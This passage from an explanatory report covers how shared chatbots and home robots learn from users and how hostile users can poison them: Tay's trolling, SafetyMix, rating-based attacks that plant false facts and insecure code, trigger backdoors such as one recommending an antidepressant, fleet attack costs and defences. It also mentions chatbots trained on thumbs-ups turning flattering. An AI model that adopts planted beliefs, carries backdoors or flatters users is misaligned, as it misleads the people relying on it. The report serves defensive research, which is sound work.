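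Other tweets came unprompted. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that it "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". IEEE Spectrum treats this as language Tay had absorbed from the trolls. That is plausible, though a single strange reply could also have come from the data Tay started with. The Verge noted that within 15 hours Tay called feminism a "cancer" and also said it loved feminism, which looks more like an echo of many different people than a view somebody had taught it.

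Microsoft's research head, Peter Lee, apologised two days after the launch. He wrote in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (Microsoft, 2016) that the company had filtered Tay's data, run user studies and stress-tested the bot, but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack", in which a coordinated group exploited a vulnerability. Vanian (2016) pointed out in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* that Lee did not explain what the oversight was. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the damage came from learning and how much from the repeat function.

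Lee also mentioned that a similar Microsoft chatbot, XiaoIce, already had about 40 million users in China. Vanian attributes its better record to the fact that it took its language from a heavily censored internet. Good behaviour with one group of users was a poor guide to what another group would do.

### BlenderBot 3 and its logs

In August 2022, Meta put a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 on a public website for adults in the United States, partly to find out how a model could learn from such conversations safely. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *BlenderBot 3*, describe a slower process than Tay's. Meta collected the conversations and planned to train on them later in large batches, instead of updating the model while people talked to it, which left time to inspect the data. Users had to accept terms that allowed this, but could untick a box to keep a conversation out of the data. They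 could mark any reply with a thumb up or down and give a reason for disliking it. A separate safety model checked both the user's and the chatbot's messages and changed the subject if either looked unsafe.

The logs still contained many utterances that no maker would want a model to imitate. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022), paid online workers judged 31% of a sample of human utterances to be poor. Of those, 42% were rude or inappropriate, and the rest had other faults, such as being off topic or nonsensical.

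In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) later analysed about 228,000 conversations, counting a conversation as adversarial if the safety model had flagged more than 5% of its messages. About 60,000 met that definition. Paid workers rated only 45% of the human messages in them as good, compared with 75% in the other conversations. They rated more of the chatbot's messages as good, 77% in the adversarial conversations and 86% in the others.

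The setting affected how people behaved. Xu and colleagues saw far less hostility in a small advertising trial before the launch than after the press and social media noticed the bot, and they mention a separate study in which a friendly cartoon face encouraged friendlier conversation. Home robots tend to have a face and to be used by people who aren't anonymous, so their logs may contain less hostility than BlenderBot's.

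### Simulated trolls

Ju and colleagues built a benchmark called SafetyMix to compare ways of cleaning such data. The task is to train a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using messages and labels from simulated users. "Helpers" label every message correctly, while several kinds of "troll" mislabel at least some. Some trolls use ordinary text, and others use difficult text, such as an insult that contains no swear words.

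Each training set has only 200 messages, about ten from each of about twenty simulated users. The researchers kept the set small on purpose, because the task would otherwise have been too easy. They tested the classifier on 1,000 correctly labelled messages, weighting safe and unsafe messages equally so that guessing would produce an error rate of about 50%.

The cleaning methods all need to spot suspicious labels without knowing the right answer. Most use cross-validation. The researchers split the training data into parts, train a model on all but one part, and use it to predict the labels in the remaining part. They repeat this until every message has a prediction. A label is suspicious if it differs from the prediction.

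The simplest method removes every suspicious message. Another removes all messages from any user whose labels disagree with the predictions too often. A combined method removes all messages from the worst users, then suspicious messages from everyone else.

The last method gives each message $x$ a soft score that also depends on its author's record:

$$\text{score}(x) = \alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)\, g(\text{other examples by the same user})$$

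Here $f(x)$ is the probability that the checking model gives to the label the user chose, and $g$ is the average of $f$ over the user's other messages. The setting $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, determines how much the message itself counts. The method drops messages that score below a threshold.

Suppose that $\alpha$ and the threshold are both 0.5, and the checking model scores a label slightly below the threshold, at $f(x) = 0.4$. The message is kept if the user's other messages average 0.9, which gives a combined score of 0.65, but removed if they average 0.2, which gives 0.3.

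The table shows the classifier's error rates when half the users were trolls. When all the users were helpers, standard training had an error rate of 4%. For "perfect removal", the researchers used the true labels to remove the bad data.

| Type of troll | Standard training | Remove messages | Remove users | Combined | Soft score | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary troll: ordinary text, 80% of labels reversed | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
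| Master troll: difficult text, 80% of labels reversed | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
| Lazy troll: ordinary text, random labels 80% of the time | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Safe troll: mixed text, all marked safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
| Unsafe troll: mixed text, all marked unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |
| Gaslight troll: difficult unsafe text only, all marked safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 30% | 5% |

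The combined method removed most of the damage from ordinary trolls. On its own, removing users did worse than removing single messages, because these trolls label a fifth of their messages correctly and removing a user discards those too, which matters when there are only 200 messages. When every user was a helper, so there was nothing to clean, the combined method raised the error rate from 4% to 5%, while the soft score left it at 4%.

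### The trolls that cleaning made worse

Against gaslight trolls, none of the methods improved on standard training, which had an error rate of 21%. Removing suspect users raised the error rate to 38%.

Ju and colleagues suggest that part of the problem is that the training data contains no correctly labelled examples of the difficult text. Without veiled insults marked as unsafe, the checking model can't learn that the label "safe" is wrong for them. This cannot be the whole explanation. In this test, user removal took out 63% of the mislabelled messages and, by the researchers' own count, no correctly labelled ones, which ought to have helped. One possible cause is that the researchers used only 24 further messages, cleaned in the same way, to decide when to stop training.

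This failure matters because conversation logs often resemble the gaslight case. People talking to a chatbot or a robot rarely label their own words, so a maker that trains on everything they say in effect marks it all as acceptable. Ju and colleagues make the same comparison for BlenderBot's logs. They tried two methods on 527 real utterances from 81 conversations, using an existing safety classifier in place of the missing labels. The soft score identified poor messages better than judging each message alone, so a user's record was still informative. But unlike the checking models in SafetyMix, that classifier had already learned to recognise unsafe text from trustworthy data elsewhere.

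These numbers are out of date. They come from a classifier with 128 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, and half the users were invented. A current model would recognise many more veiled insults without any training on the logs.

### From BlenderBot 3x to today's filters

In 2023, Xu and colleagues reported that a small version of Meta's BlenderBot chatbot got worse when all the human messages from the BlenderBot logs were added to its training data. The share of its answers that an automatic rater classified as good fell from 83.3% to 79.0%. The researchers therefore trained a reward model, which predicts whether people would rate an answer as good, and used it to decide which of the chatbot's own replies to encourage or discourage.

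Trust scores for users accounted for only a small part of the improvement. A reward model trained on the public's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was right 80.7% of the time, and dropping feedback from unreliable users raised this to 82.0%. Training it instead on about 23,000 judgements by paid workers gave 88.8%, and combining the two sources gave 89.2%. Paid workers rated 94.4% of the final model's answers as good, compared with 85.3% of the original model's.

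People who were hostile in conversation often gave honest feedback, so a maker that discards all their ratings may lose useful data. However, *AI Integrity* (2026) points out that outsiders could reward bad answers on purpose, so the maker can't assume that ratings are honest.

More recent work looks for feedback in what users say next. For *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), Jin, Xu and colleagues at Meta and Johns Hopkins University classified messages from WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In 26.5% of user messages, the user tried again and indicated what had been wrong. Only 1.25% were plain praise. The researchers had a model use the complaints to rewrite the unsatisfactory answers, then used preference tuning to make answers like the rewrites more likely.

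Most of the improvement came from filtering. Without it, the trained model gained 2.5 points in a test based on real users' requests and 3.3 points on standard benchmarks. When a reward model first removed low-quality material, including rewrites that scored below the original answer, the gains were 23.4 and 17.7 points. Other researchers have also found raw feedback hard to use. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports an improvement on one benchmark but none on a harder one. *WildReward* (2026) discards whole classes of WildChat conversations, such as those that need images or web searches, before searching the rest for feedback.

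These filters mainly select for usefulness, and they can reject good corrections. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in good answers and had models repair them, with and without a user's comment. They then had a strong AI judge compare the two repairs in cases where only the one made with the comment had fixed the error. The judge chose the corrected answer only 54.6% of the time when a large model had made the repairs, compared with 80.9% for a small model. Errors that a large model cannot find without help are also hard for an AI judge to detect, so an automatic filter may discard the feedback a model could learn the most from.

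Don-Yehiya and colleagues also used a model to classify feedback from real conversations, and a human checker mostly accepted the results. Only 47.9% of the feedback was classified as applying to everyone who asks the same question. In a home, the share may well be lower. For example, an honest user's correction, "No, the bins go out on Thursday", is useful on that user's street but wrong almost everywhere else.

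### Learning without a filter

Some recent methods learn from conversation more directly. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, have a model reread its own answer after seeing the user's next message. For each word or part of a word $y_i$ in the answer, they compute

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

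where $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns, $x$ is the conversation so far, $o$ is the user's next message and $y_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before $y_i$. Training makes a word more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If someone asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains, the surplus words receive negative values.

An unrelated next message produces values close to zero, so the model learns almost nothing from it. Because the method tolerates this noise, the researchers could train on a random sample of WildChat, which brought small gains in following instructions and a slight loss in mathematics and coding. The method also adapts quickly. With a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, an AI judge preferred the trained model to the original more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions. When the researchers reversed the user's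 taste after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. But Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method cannot distinguish a well-meant reaction from a hostile one.

In *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested what a hostile user can do to a model that learns from its users during a conversation, as Tay was supposed to. Their system updates a small add-on to the model's weights after each user message and discards it when the session ends. Across four models, conversations that gradually became more hostile produced a harmful answer an average of 13 percentage points more often with learning on than with the same messages and learning off. When the researchers counted only the hostile user's most successful attempt out of ten, the difference was 22 points.

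The results favour checking text before training on it over looking for signs of an attack in the weights afterwards. A screening model that read incoming messages flagged all 100 hostile conversations before the final request. A monitor that looked for suspicious changes in one model's weights missed every successful attack. A more sensitive version flagged 80% of hostile sessions but also 81% of ordinary ones. A maker that receives only weight changes from its robots cannot check the text, so it has to look for outliers among the changes.

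Screening worked here because the messages were openly harmful, but poisoned text can be much harder to spot. In *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2026), an attacker corrupted fewer than 0.6% of the dialogue rounds, and a counselling model reliably learned to recommend one antidepressant when a trigger was present. Its ordinary answers did not get noticeably worse. A trust score offers little protection against someone who behaves well almost all the time. In the soft-score example, a record of 0.9 was enough for a doubtful message to be kept.

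### One account, several speakers

All the user-level methods assume that each account represents one person, but a home robot usually has one account for all the speech it hears, including speech from children, guests and the television.

Suppose a robot's account holds 40 earlier messages. A mother supplied 30 of them, with an average trust of 0.9, and her teenage son supplied 10, with an average of 0.2 because he was mostly trying to teach the robot to swear. The account's average is 0.725. If the son now says something with $f(x) = 0.4$, his mother's messages raise the soft score to about 0.56, and his message stays in the training data. With a record of his own, he would have scored 0.3 and the filter would have dropped the message. If he did most of the talking, his messages would lower her scores instead, and a rule that removes whole users could discard everything she said.

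The training method of Jin and colleagues would have a related problem with shared accounts. It summarises each user's history in a short description and trains the model to suit that person, but the description of a shared account would combine several people and fit none of them.

Speaker recognition would let the maker keep a separate record for each voice, much as some of the memory systems described earlier keep separate notes for each person, but each record would be shorter. SafetyMix shows that about ten messages per user can be enough to help, but a dinner guest may say only three things to the robot. Suppose the checking model has a 20% chance of wrongly disputing each message from an honest speaker, and a rule drops anyone with more than half their messages in dispute. If the errors are independent, the rule drops about 10% of honest speakers after three messages, but only 0.6%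 after ten.

The cautious choice is to leave unfamiliar speakers out of training until they have a track record. Jin and colleagues did something similar when they kept only users with enough history and meaningful feedback. But they also found that training on 1,268 people who each contributed a little worked better than training on the same amount of data from 10 people, so a maker should be careful about leaving out occasional speakers. A maker with many thousands of robots could ignore guests without losing much, because presumably most of them either have their own robot to talk to or don't otherwise talk to one.

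Children are harder to deal with, because a child who tests a robot with rude words produces the same record as a troll. Removing that child's speech keeps the rude words out of the shared model, but it also removes examples of how children talk, which a maker of family robots needs. A possible compromise, based on the combined method, is to remove the suspicious messages and set a high threshold for excluding a speaker entirely.

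A robot also can't tell from a voice profile whether a particular remark deserves trust. Someone may be reliable about their own taste in music but not about medicines, and a single average across topics hides the difference. The original problem returns when the robot mistakes a guest for the owner, because it then judges the guest by the owner's record.

The television defeats user records in another way. A method like that of Kleine Buening and colleagues learns almost nothing from irrelevant remarks, so an unrelated line from a film may do little harm. But a line such as "No, that's wrong" sounds like a reaction to what the robot has just said. When a popular programme or advertisement is on, the same line can reach thousands of robots at once, through accounts with excellent records. No single household looks suspicious, so the maker would have to compare households to notice that their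 robots all heard the same thing in the same minute.

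## Steering a shared model through ratings

A maker that distrusts what people say to its robots can train on their ratings instead, but this may not protect the model from manipulation, even though a thumbs-up contains no insults or false claims and the rated reply came from the maker's own model. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a user who could only write requests and rate the answers, and got language models to favour false statements and insecure code.

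### From a rating to a change in the weights

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the several steps that preference tuning used to take, then proposes a shortcut. Engineers first trained a language model on examples of good answers. They had it write two answers to each of many requests, asked people which was better, and trained a reward model to predict those choices. Then they trained the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for straying too far from the model produced by the first step.

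The shortcut, known as DPO, leaves out the separate reward model. It compares the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, with a frozen copy of the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a request $x$ and an answer $y$, let

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

This number is zero at the start, positive if training has made the answer likelier and negative if it has made it less likely. DPO adjusts the weights to minimise

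$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)]\big)\right]$$

where $y_w$ is the answer people preferred, $y_l$ is the one they rejected, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the pairs. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and a higher $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point. In words, training raises the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round have the most influence.

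A robot normally gives one spoken reply, so its owner has nothing to compare it with. The method in Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, suits this case better because it needs only a verdict of good or bad on each answer. With equal weight on praise and criticism, it minimises

$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \sigma\big(f\beta\,[r_\theta(x,y) - z_0]\big)\right]$$

where $f$ is $+1$ for a thumbs-up and $-1$ for a thumbs-down. The reference point $z_0$ measures how far the model's answers in general have moved away from those of the starting model. A praised answer has to gain more than this general shift, so the model makes no progress by changing everything at once. KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion weights. In one test it still did so after the researchers had thrown away 90% of the praised answers, which should appeal to a maker whose owners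 seldom press the button.

Neither formula takes account of whether an answer is true or how the user got the model to give it.

### Three reasons to trust ratings

Hillel and colleagues list three common reasons for treating users' ratings as low-risk. The best known is dilution, the idea that one person's bad ratings should have little effect among everyone else's. Many researchers also thought that preference tuning changed a model's tone and style but not its knowledge. The third reason is that users cannot write the answers they rate.

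The last of these is a weak protection, because users write the requests. An attacker can word a request so that the model sometimes gives a false answer and sometimes the true one, then upvote the false answer and downvote the true one. In the maker's records, this looks like a customer who liked some replies and disliked others. After the next round of tuning, the model is more likely to give the false answer when somebody else asks about the same subject in the ordinary way.

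The attacker's upvotes have the most effect per conversation when the model gives the false answer about half the time. Suppose the model has only two possible answers and gives the false one with probability $p$. The attacker then gets the chance to upvote it with probability $p$. Each upvote pushes that answer up in proportion to $1-p$, since a near-certain answer has little room to rise. The average push per conversation is therefore proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is one half and about 0.01 when $p$ is 1% or 99%.

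It was easy to get the false answer close to half the time. Requests of this kind produced it 43% of the time with GPT-5, 47% with Qwen 2.5-7B and 68% with Zephyr-7B-beta. The researchers used GPT-5 only for this check and did not try to retrain it.

### What the false ratings changed

The main results come from Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion weights. Hillel and colleagues mixed false ratings with ordinary ones from a public dataset, tuned the model on the mixture and then asked it about the subject without including the attacker's special request. They assembled the ratings with a script rather than collecting them through a live chat service.

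The attacks promoted invented animals, false financial news, and code that skips a security check when it connects to a website. In the two-option tests, the model chose between the attacker's answer and a sound one. In the open tests, it wrote its own answer, which another model judged.

| What the attacker promoted | Method | False ratings | Test | Attacker's answer after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
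| Invented animal | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | Two options | 65% |
| False financial news | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | Two options | 81% |
| False financial news | KTO | 100, plus 10,000 ordinary ratings | Two options | 73% |
| Insecure code | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | Two options | 53% |
| Insecure code | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | Open | 60% |
| Invented facts | KTO | 5,000 of 10,000 | Open | 16% |
| Invented animal | DPO | 200 of 2,000 | Two options | 11% |
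| Invented animal | DPO | 200 of 2,000 | Open | 5% |

Before the attack, the model chose the invented animal 5% of the time and the false news 34% of the time. The 34% reflects a small model's tendency to guess about financial events. When the attacker's requests left out the question a later user would ask, the rate for the invented animal rose to 51%, a smaller increase than when they included it.

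These results show that preference tuning can affect more than style. They are also evidence against the simplest form of the dilution argument, because 100 false ratings had a large effect even among 10,000 ordinary ones.

### Choosing a false answer and volunteering it

A two-option test makes the attack look stronger than it would in conversation with a robot, because a model that picked at random would choose the attacker's answer half the time. The rise from 5% to 51% could therefore mean that the model stopped preferring the true answer but did not come to prefer the false one. The 65%, 73% and 81% results are harder to explain that way.

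The model mostly did not repeat invented facts or false news in its open answers. Hillel and colleagues tried datasets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 ratings, with 10%, 30% or 40% of them false. In every combination, the model went back to the kind of answer it had given before the attack. In an experiment they describe as preliminary, it gave the attacker's answer only 16% of the time even when half of 10,000 ratings were false.

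The restriction to requests and ratings seems to account for much of this. In a separate test, the researchers gave themselves access to the training data and paired the plain question with the false answer. With 200 such examples among 2,000, the model chose the invented animal in 97% of two-option tests and described it as real in 93% of open answers. Preference tuning can thus teach a model a false fact thoroughly, but praise for an answer that the model gave to a contrived request carries over poorly.

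By contrast, insecure code appeared in 60% of open answers after only 200 false ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to make it assert something new. A model trained on public code has seen plenty of programs that skip the check. By the same reasoning, it would be easier to strengthen a robot's existing bad habits than to plant a false belief about medicines, though nobody has tested this on a robot.

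The training settings may also have exaggerated the two-option results. The learning rate, which determines how far each batch of examples moves the weights, was 0.0001. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend starting at a twentieth of that, 0.000005, for KTO, including when the training changes only a small add-on to the model, as it did here. A maker that followed this advice would probably see smaller shifts from the same ratings. For the open tests, Hillel and colleagues lowered the rate to 0.00002 to keep the model from collapsing, and went through the data three times.

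The effects were much weaker under DPO, where the figure rose only from 5% to 11%, compared with 65% under KTO. Hillel and colleagues nevertheless call the effects comparable and conclude that the vulnerability doesn't depend on the formula. The safest reading is that they have shown a substantial problem with KTO and a hint of one with DPO.

Both models in the study are also small by current standards, and a commercial service may have safeguards that no outsider can test.

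### Why the count matters more than the share

Hillel and colleagues varied the numbers of false and ordinary ratings and found that the attack's success depended mainly on the number of false ones. They suggest that the false ratings all push the model's weights in the same direction, while ordinary ratings about recipes or homework push in unrelated directions and so cancel very little of the false ratings' effect.

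The DPO formula makes this more precise. Suppose that people disagree about two answers to the same question, and that a share $q$ of them prefer the false one. If training continued until it had fully fitted these ratings, then

$$\frac{\pi(\text{false})}{\pi(\text{true})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{false})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{true})} \left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the model initially gives the false answer 5% of the time (odds of 1 to 19). If half the raters on this question favour the false answer, the last factor is 1 and the probability doesn't change. If 60% favour it, the factor is about 58 and the probability rises to 75%. Ratings on other questions don't appear in the formula.

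If no honest owner has rated the question, $q$ is 1 and the formula sets no upper limit on how far the model moves. The shift then depends on how much the model trains on the false examples, and therefore largely on how many there are. The formula is a simplification, because training a real model on one question affects its answers to others. Still, it shows why an obscure subject makes a good target. Few honest ratings counter the attacker's there, however many the maker collects on other subjects.

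KTO has some built-in resistance to wrong ratings. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that an example has almost no influence on training once $r_\theta$ is very far above or below the reference point, so training tends to ignore a praised answer whose $r_\theta$ has become very low. But $r_\theta$ is zero for every answer when training begins, so a praised false claim about a new subject gets full weight.

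The largest study of whether poisoning depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data concerns an earlier stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They planted a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish when its input contained a trigger phrase. The attack worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. The attack did not work with 100 documents.

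The same pattern held when the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. A given number of poisoned examples worked about as well among 100,000 clean examples as among 1,000.

This supports Hillel and colleagues' explanation, but the attacker in these experiments had two advantages over a robot owner. The attacker could write the whole poisoned text, and could use a trigger that no honest example contained, so nothing in the clean data contradicted the lesson. A claim about a common painkiller would be harder to teach the model, because other owners ask about painkillers too. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data slowly weakened one of their backdoors, and they did not test whether the others would survive all the later training a commercial model receives.

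*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows in theory that a single dishonest rater can, in the worst case, make the outcome of one training method arbitrarily bad. In its example, the rater exaggerates a preference about something that no other rater cares about. Public rankings of AI models have a similar weakness. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) reports that, in a simulation, hundreds of extra votes could raise a model's position in a ranking based on about 1.7 million votes. However, votes in a ranking do not change any model's weights.

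### One hundred ratings in a fleet of 20,000

In the invented fleet described earlier, 20,000 robots each supply five ratings a month, so 20 homes could submit 100 false ratings in a month.

That would be one false rating in 1,000, compared with about one in 100 in the most diluted test by Hillel and colleagues. Twenty homes would be enough to repeat the 73% result for false news if the effect depends only on the number of false ratings, but the attacker would need 1,000 ratings, from 200 homes, if it depends only on their share of the dataset. The existing evidence favours the figure of 20 homes, but no published test of this attack has used a dataset as large as the fleet's.

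The attacker's choice of subject also matters. Honest ratings on medicines would be spread over many drugs and ailments, so if the attacker picked one unusual supplement, perhaps only two or three honest ratings would be relevant to it.

But people ask robots open questions. The only reported attack that made a model state invented facts in open answers used 5,000 false ratings, as many as 1,000 homes can give in a month. Those ratings made up half of the dataset. Matching that share in this fleet would take 10,000 homes, and the robots might still give the false answer only 16% of the time. An attacker who wanted to strengthen an existing bad habit, as with the insecure code, might need only 200 ratings, or 40 homes. For a robot, such a habit might be starting a task without asking the owner to confirm.

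### Limits on ratings per account

Capping the number of ratings from each account forces the attacker to get more accounts. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) puts the cost of an attack on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on the answers of anonymous models, at

$$\left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}}$$

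Here $N$ is the number of actions the attacker needs, $m$ is the maximum number of actions per account, and the first two $c$ terms are the prices of an account and an action. The last term is the cost of software that recognises which model wrote an answer. Without limits, that software would be almost the only expense, at about $440. Someone attacking a robot fleet does not need the software, because every robot runs the same model.

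Robot makers have an advantage here because they can tie each account to a physical machine. With $N = 100$ and $m = 5$, the attacker needs 20 robots. Renting 20 of 1X's NEO humanoids at $499 a month each would cost almost $10,000 a month. Talking toys would cost far less. The protection also disappears if the maker's app lets people open extra accounts without a robot, or if the attacker takes over other people's accounts.

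The cap should apply to each round of training. A limit of five ratings a month does little if the maker tunes the model once a year on everything it has collected, because two homes could supply 120 ratings. Also limiting each household to one rating per subject would raise the number of homes needed to steer the model from 20 to 100. This would have little effect on honest owners, as few of them need to rate several answers about the same supplement.

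Makers can also look for accounts with unusual rating patterns. In the Chatbot Arena study, statistical tests caught attackers who voted at random whenever their target model was absent, but attackers who copied the public ranking went undetected. Five ratings a month is very little data for such a test, and trust scores for users have the same problem. According to the study, these measures make an attack much more expensive but don't prevent it, since somebody with enough money could hire real people to vote.

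### Ratings on answers the user dictated

The attack by Hillel and colleagues depends on the user putting the false claim, or part of it, into the request. A maker could therefore discard any rating where the answer mostly repeats what the user just said. This would also discard some honest owners' ratings, such as a thumbs-up for repeating a sentence or reading back a shopping list on request, but those ratings teach the model little.

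Comparing the wording would catch the crudest attempts. It would work less well against attacks like the insecure code, where the request specified one small detail and the model wrote the rest. Blocking particular phrasings would not help much either, because when the researchers varied the wording of their requests, the attack worked just as well in two-option tests and slightly better in open ones.

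A more thorough check would be to remove the user's special instructions and put the plain question to the current model many times. If the model never gives the praised answer, the rating probably reflects the instructions, and a person should review it before it goes into training. This would also hold back some useful praise, such as when an owner had guided the robot to a better answer than it would have found alone. Hillel and colleagues did not test either version of this filter, or any other defence.

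### Testing the tuned model

After each round of tuning, the maker can test the model on questions that have known answers and were kept out of training. The questions have to cover the right subjects. When Hillel and colleagues planted examples directly, the model came to describe an invented animal as real in 93% of open answers. Its score on a general knowledge test only fell from 63.2% to 62.9%, so a maker that relied on that test would have released the model.

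It is hard to write test questions about something an attacker has yet to invent, but the maker could use the ratings to find subjects to test. It could group the praised answers by subject, pick out factual claims that several households had praised, and ask the model about each one before and after tuning. Someone would then check the claims on which the model's answers had changed. Two-option questions are useful for this because they revealed shifts that did not yet show in open answers. Open questions are still necessary because their answers are closer to what owners will hear.

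### Giving ratings less power

Some makers may prefer to stop training directly on users' ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a commercial chatbot system, reports that models trained to predict a thumbs-up were unsuitable as a direct training target. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night, so training on it encouraged flattery, a problem OpenAI also had with GPT-4o. After a failed experiment, the developers used predicted ratings only as extra scores for ranking several answers the model had already written. This ranking can favour a false answer only if the model already produces one, which should make the attack harder, though the developers adopted it because of honest users' rating habits.

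A maker can also collect a small set of ratings from people it trusts. *CleanRM* (2026) trains a reward model on a large amount of unreliable feedback and a small amount known to be good. In its examples, language models trained with other reward models complied with requests designed to bypass their safety rules, while those trained with CleanRM refused. These examples were selected, and the method deals with noisy feedback, which is easier to average out than a coordinated campaign.

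For deliberate attacks, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, propose removing the ratings that could do the most damage if they were false. Their method needs no guess about which ones are. In a simplified version of DPO, reversing the preference in pair $i$ always shifts that pair's contribution to training by the same amount,

$$s_i = \beta\,\lVert \psi(x,y_w) - \psi(x,y_l) \rVert$$

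where $\psi$ is a list of numbers that describes a request and an answer. The score is high when the two answers are very different, and it is the same whichever of them the rater preferred, so an attacker cannot lower it by changing a vote. The maker removes the $K$ pairs with the highest scores, where $K$ is the largest number of false ratings it expects. A gentler version keeps them but gives them less weight.

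To test this, the researchers reversed 30% of 160,000 pairs. They then measured how far the resulting model's choices were from those of a model trained on the true ratings, with zero meaning no difference. When the attacker had reversed the highest-scoring pairs, removing them cut the distance from 0.155 to 0.018. A subtler attack aimed at a particular outcome was harder to stop. The best version of the defence reached a distance of 0.118, compared with 0.130 for ordinary DPO with the same extra penalty for moving away from the starting model.

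With smaller attacks, such as one that supplies 0.1% of a fleet's ratings, the loss of good data could outweigh the benefit. The defence also assumes an attacker who reverses existing preferences. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) makes the same assumption and notes that such an attacker cannot add new comparisons. A robot owner can add them by starting a conversation on any subject.

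The maker can also change how it combines ratings. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests replacing averages with voting rules that are harder to manipulate, such as choosing the answer that would beat every other in a one-to-one vote. It also proposes modelling the differences between groups of raters. Neither idea helps when only attackers have rated a subject.

Makers may not need ratings for tasks whose results a computer can check. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that training on rewards from fixed rules leaves an attacker no preference labels to corrupt. A sensor can confirm that a robot has locked the door, but no rule can establish whether it comforted a lonely person. Makers will probably still want owners' opinions of conversations, especially since Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that users notice errors that automatic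 judges miss.

A home robot's training examples may include camera images, which an attacker could also corrupt. *DPOison-VL* (2026) attacks the preference tuning of models that process both images and text by corrupting the images and leaving the preferences unchanged. Compressing or slightly distorting the images before training weakened the attack in some cases but did not reliably prevent it. A limit on ratings per account would not detect the attack either, since the ratings could all be honest.

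## Corrupted demonstrations and success labels in the training of movement

A robot that does chores has to learn how to move as well as what to say. Its maker can record people steering robots through each task, which is slow and expensive, or let the robots practise and train them on the runs that went well. Either way, bad examples can end up in the training data.

### How 96 robots learned from one another

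*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes Collective Experience Learning, in which up to 96 robots pooled data from their runs to improve a shared vision-language-action model. The robots were two-armed AgiBot G2s that worked at tables on five tasks, including folding a T-shirt and packing a phone and its accessories into a box.

Operators first recorded demonstrations, then watched the robots try each task and took over when something went wrong. These corrections raised the average success rate from 36.3% to 81.0%. The robots then practised on their own. After each run, an operator marked it as a success or a failure and reset the table.

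The system stores the successful runs and trains the model to imitate them. It never imitates failed runs, but uses them to decide what to practise. It takes up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions from just before the end of a failed run and searches the store for successful runs that passed through a similar situation. It typically picks the ten closest matches, extends each by a second at both ends, and makes training use those segments more often. After each search, the weight $w_i$ of a short stretch of movement changes to

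$$w_i \leftarrow 0.88\,w_i + m_i$$

where $m_i$ is the share of the stretch that lies inside a matched segment. Training picks stretches in proportion to their weights. One that matches every failure approaches a weight of about 8.3, and the weight halves after five or six searches without a match. The updated model goes back to all the robots, which use it for their next runs.

With 96 robots, success at packing phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. The researchers measured this in 120 trials on two robots that had contributed no training data. A training run with the full fleet took less than eight hours and produced 9,834 attempts.

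Smaller fleets did less well. With 16 robots, success at the same task reached 86.7%, but only 64.2% when the researchers switched off the search and trained evenly on all the successful runs. With eight robots, the model ended up worse than it started on two of the five tasks, possibly because the robots had recorded too few useful successes.

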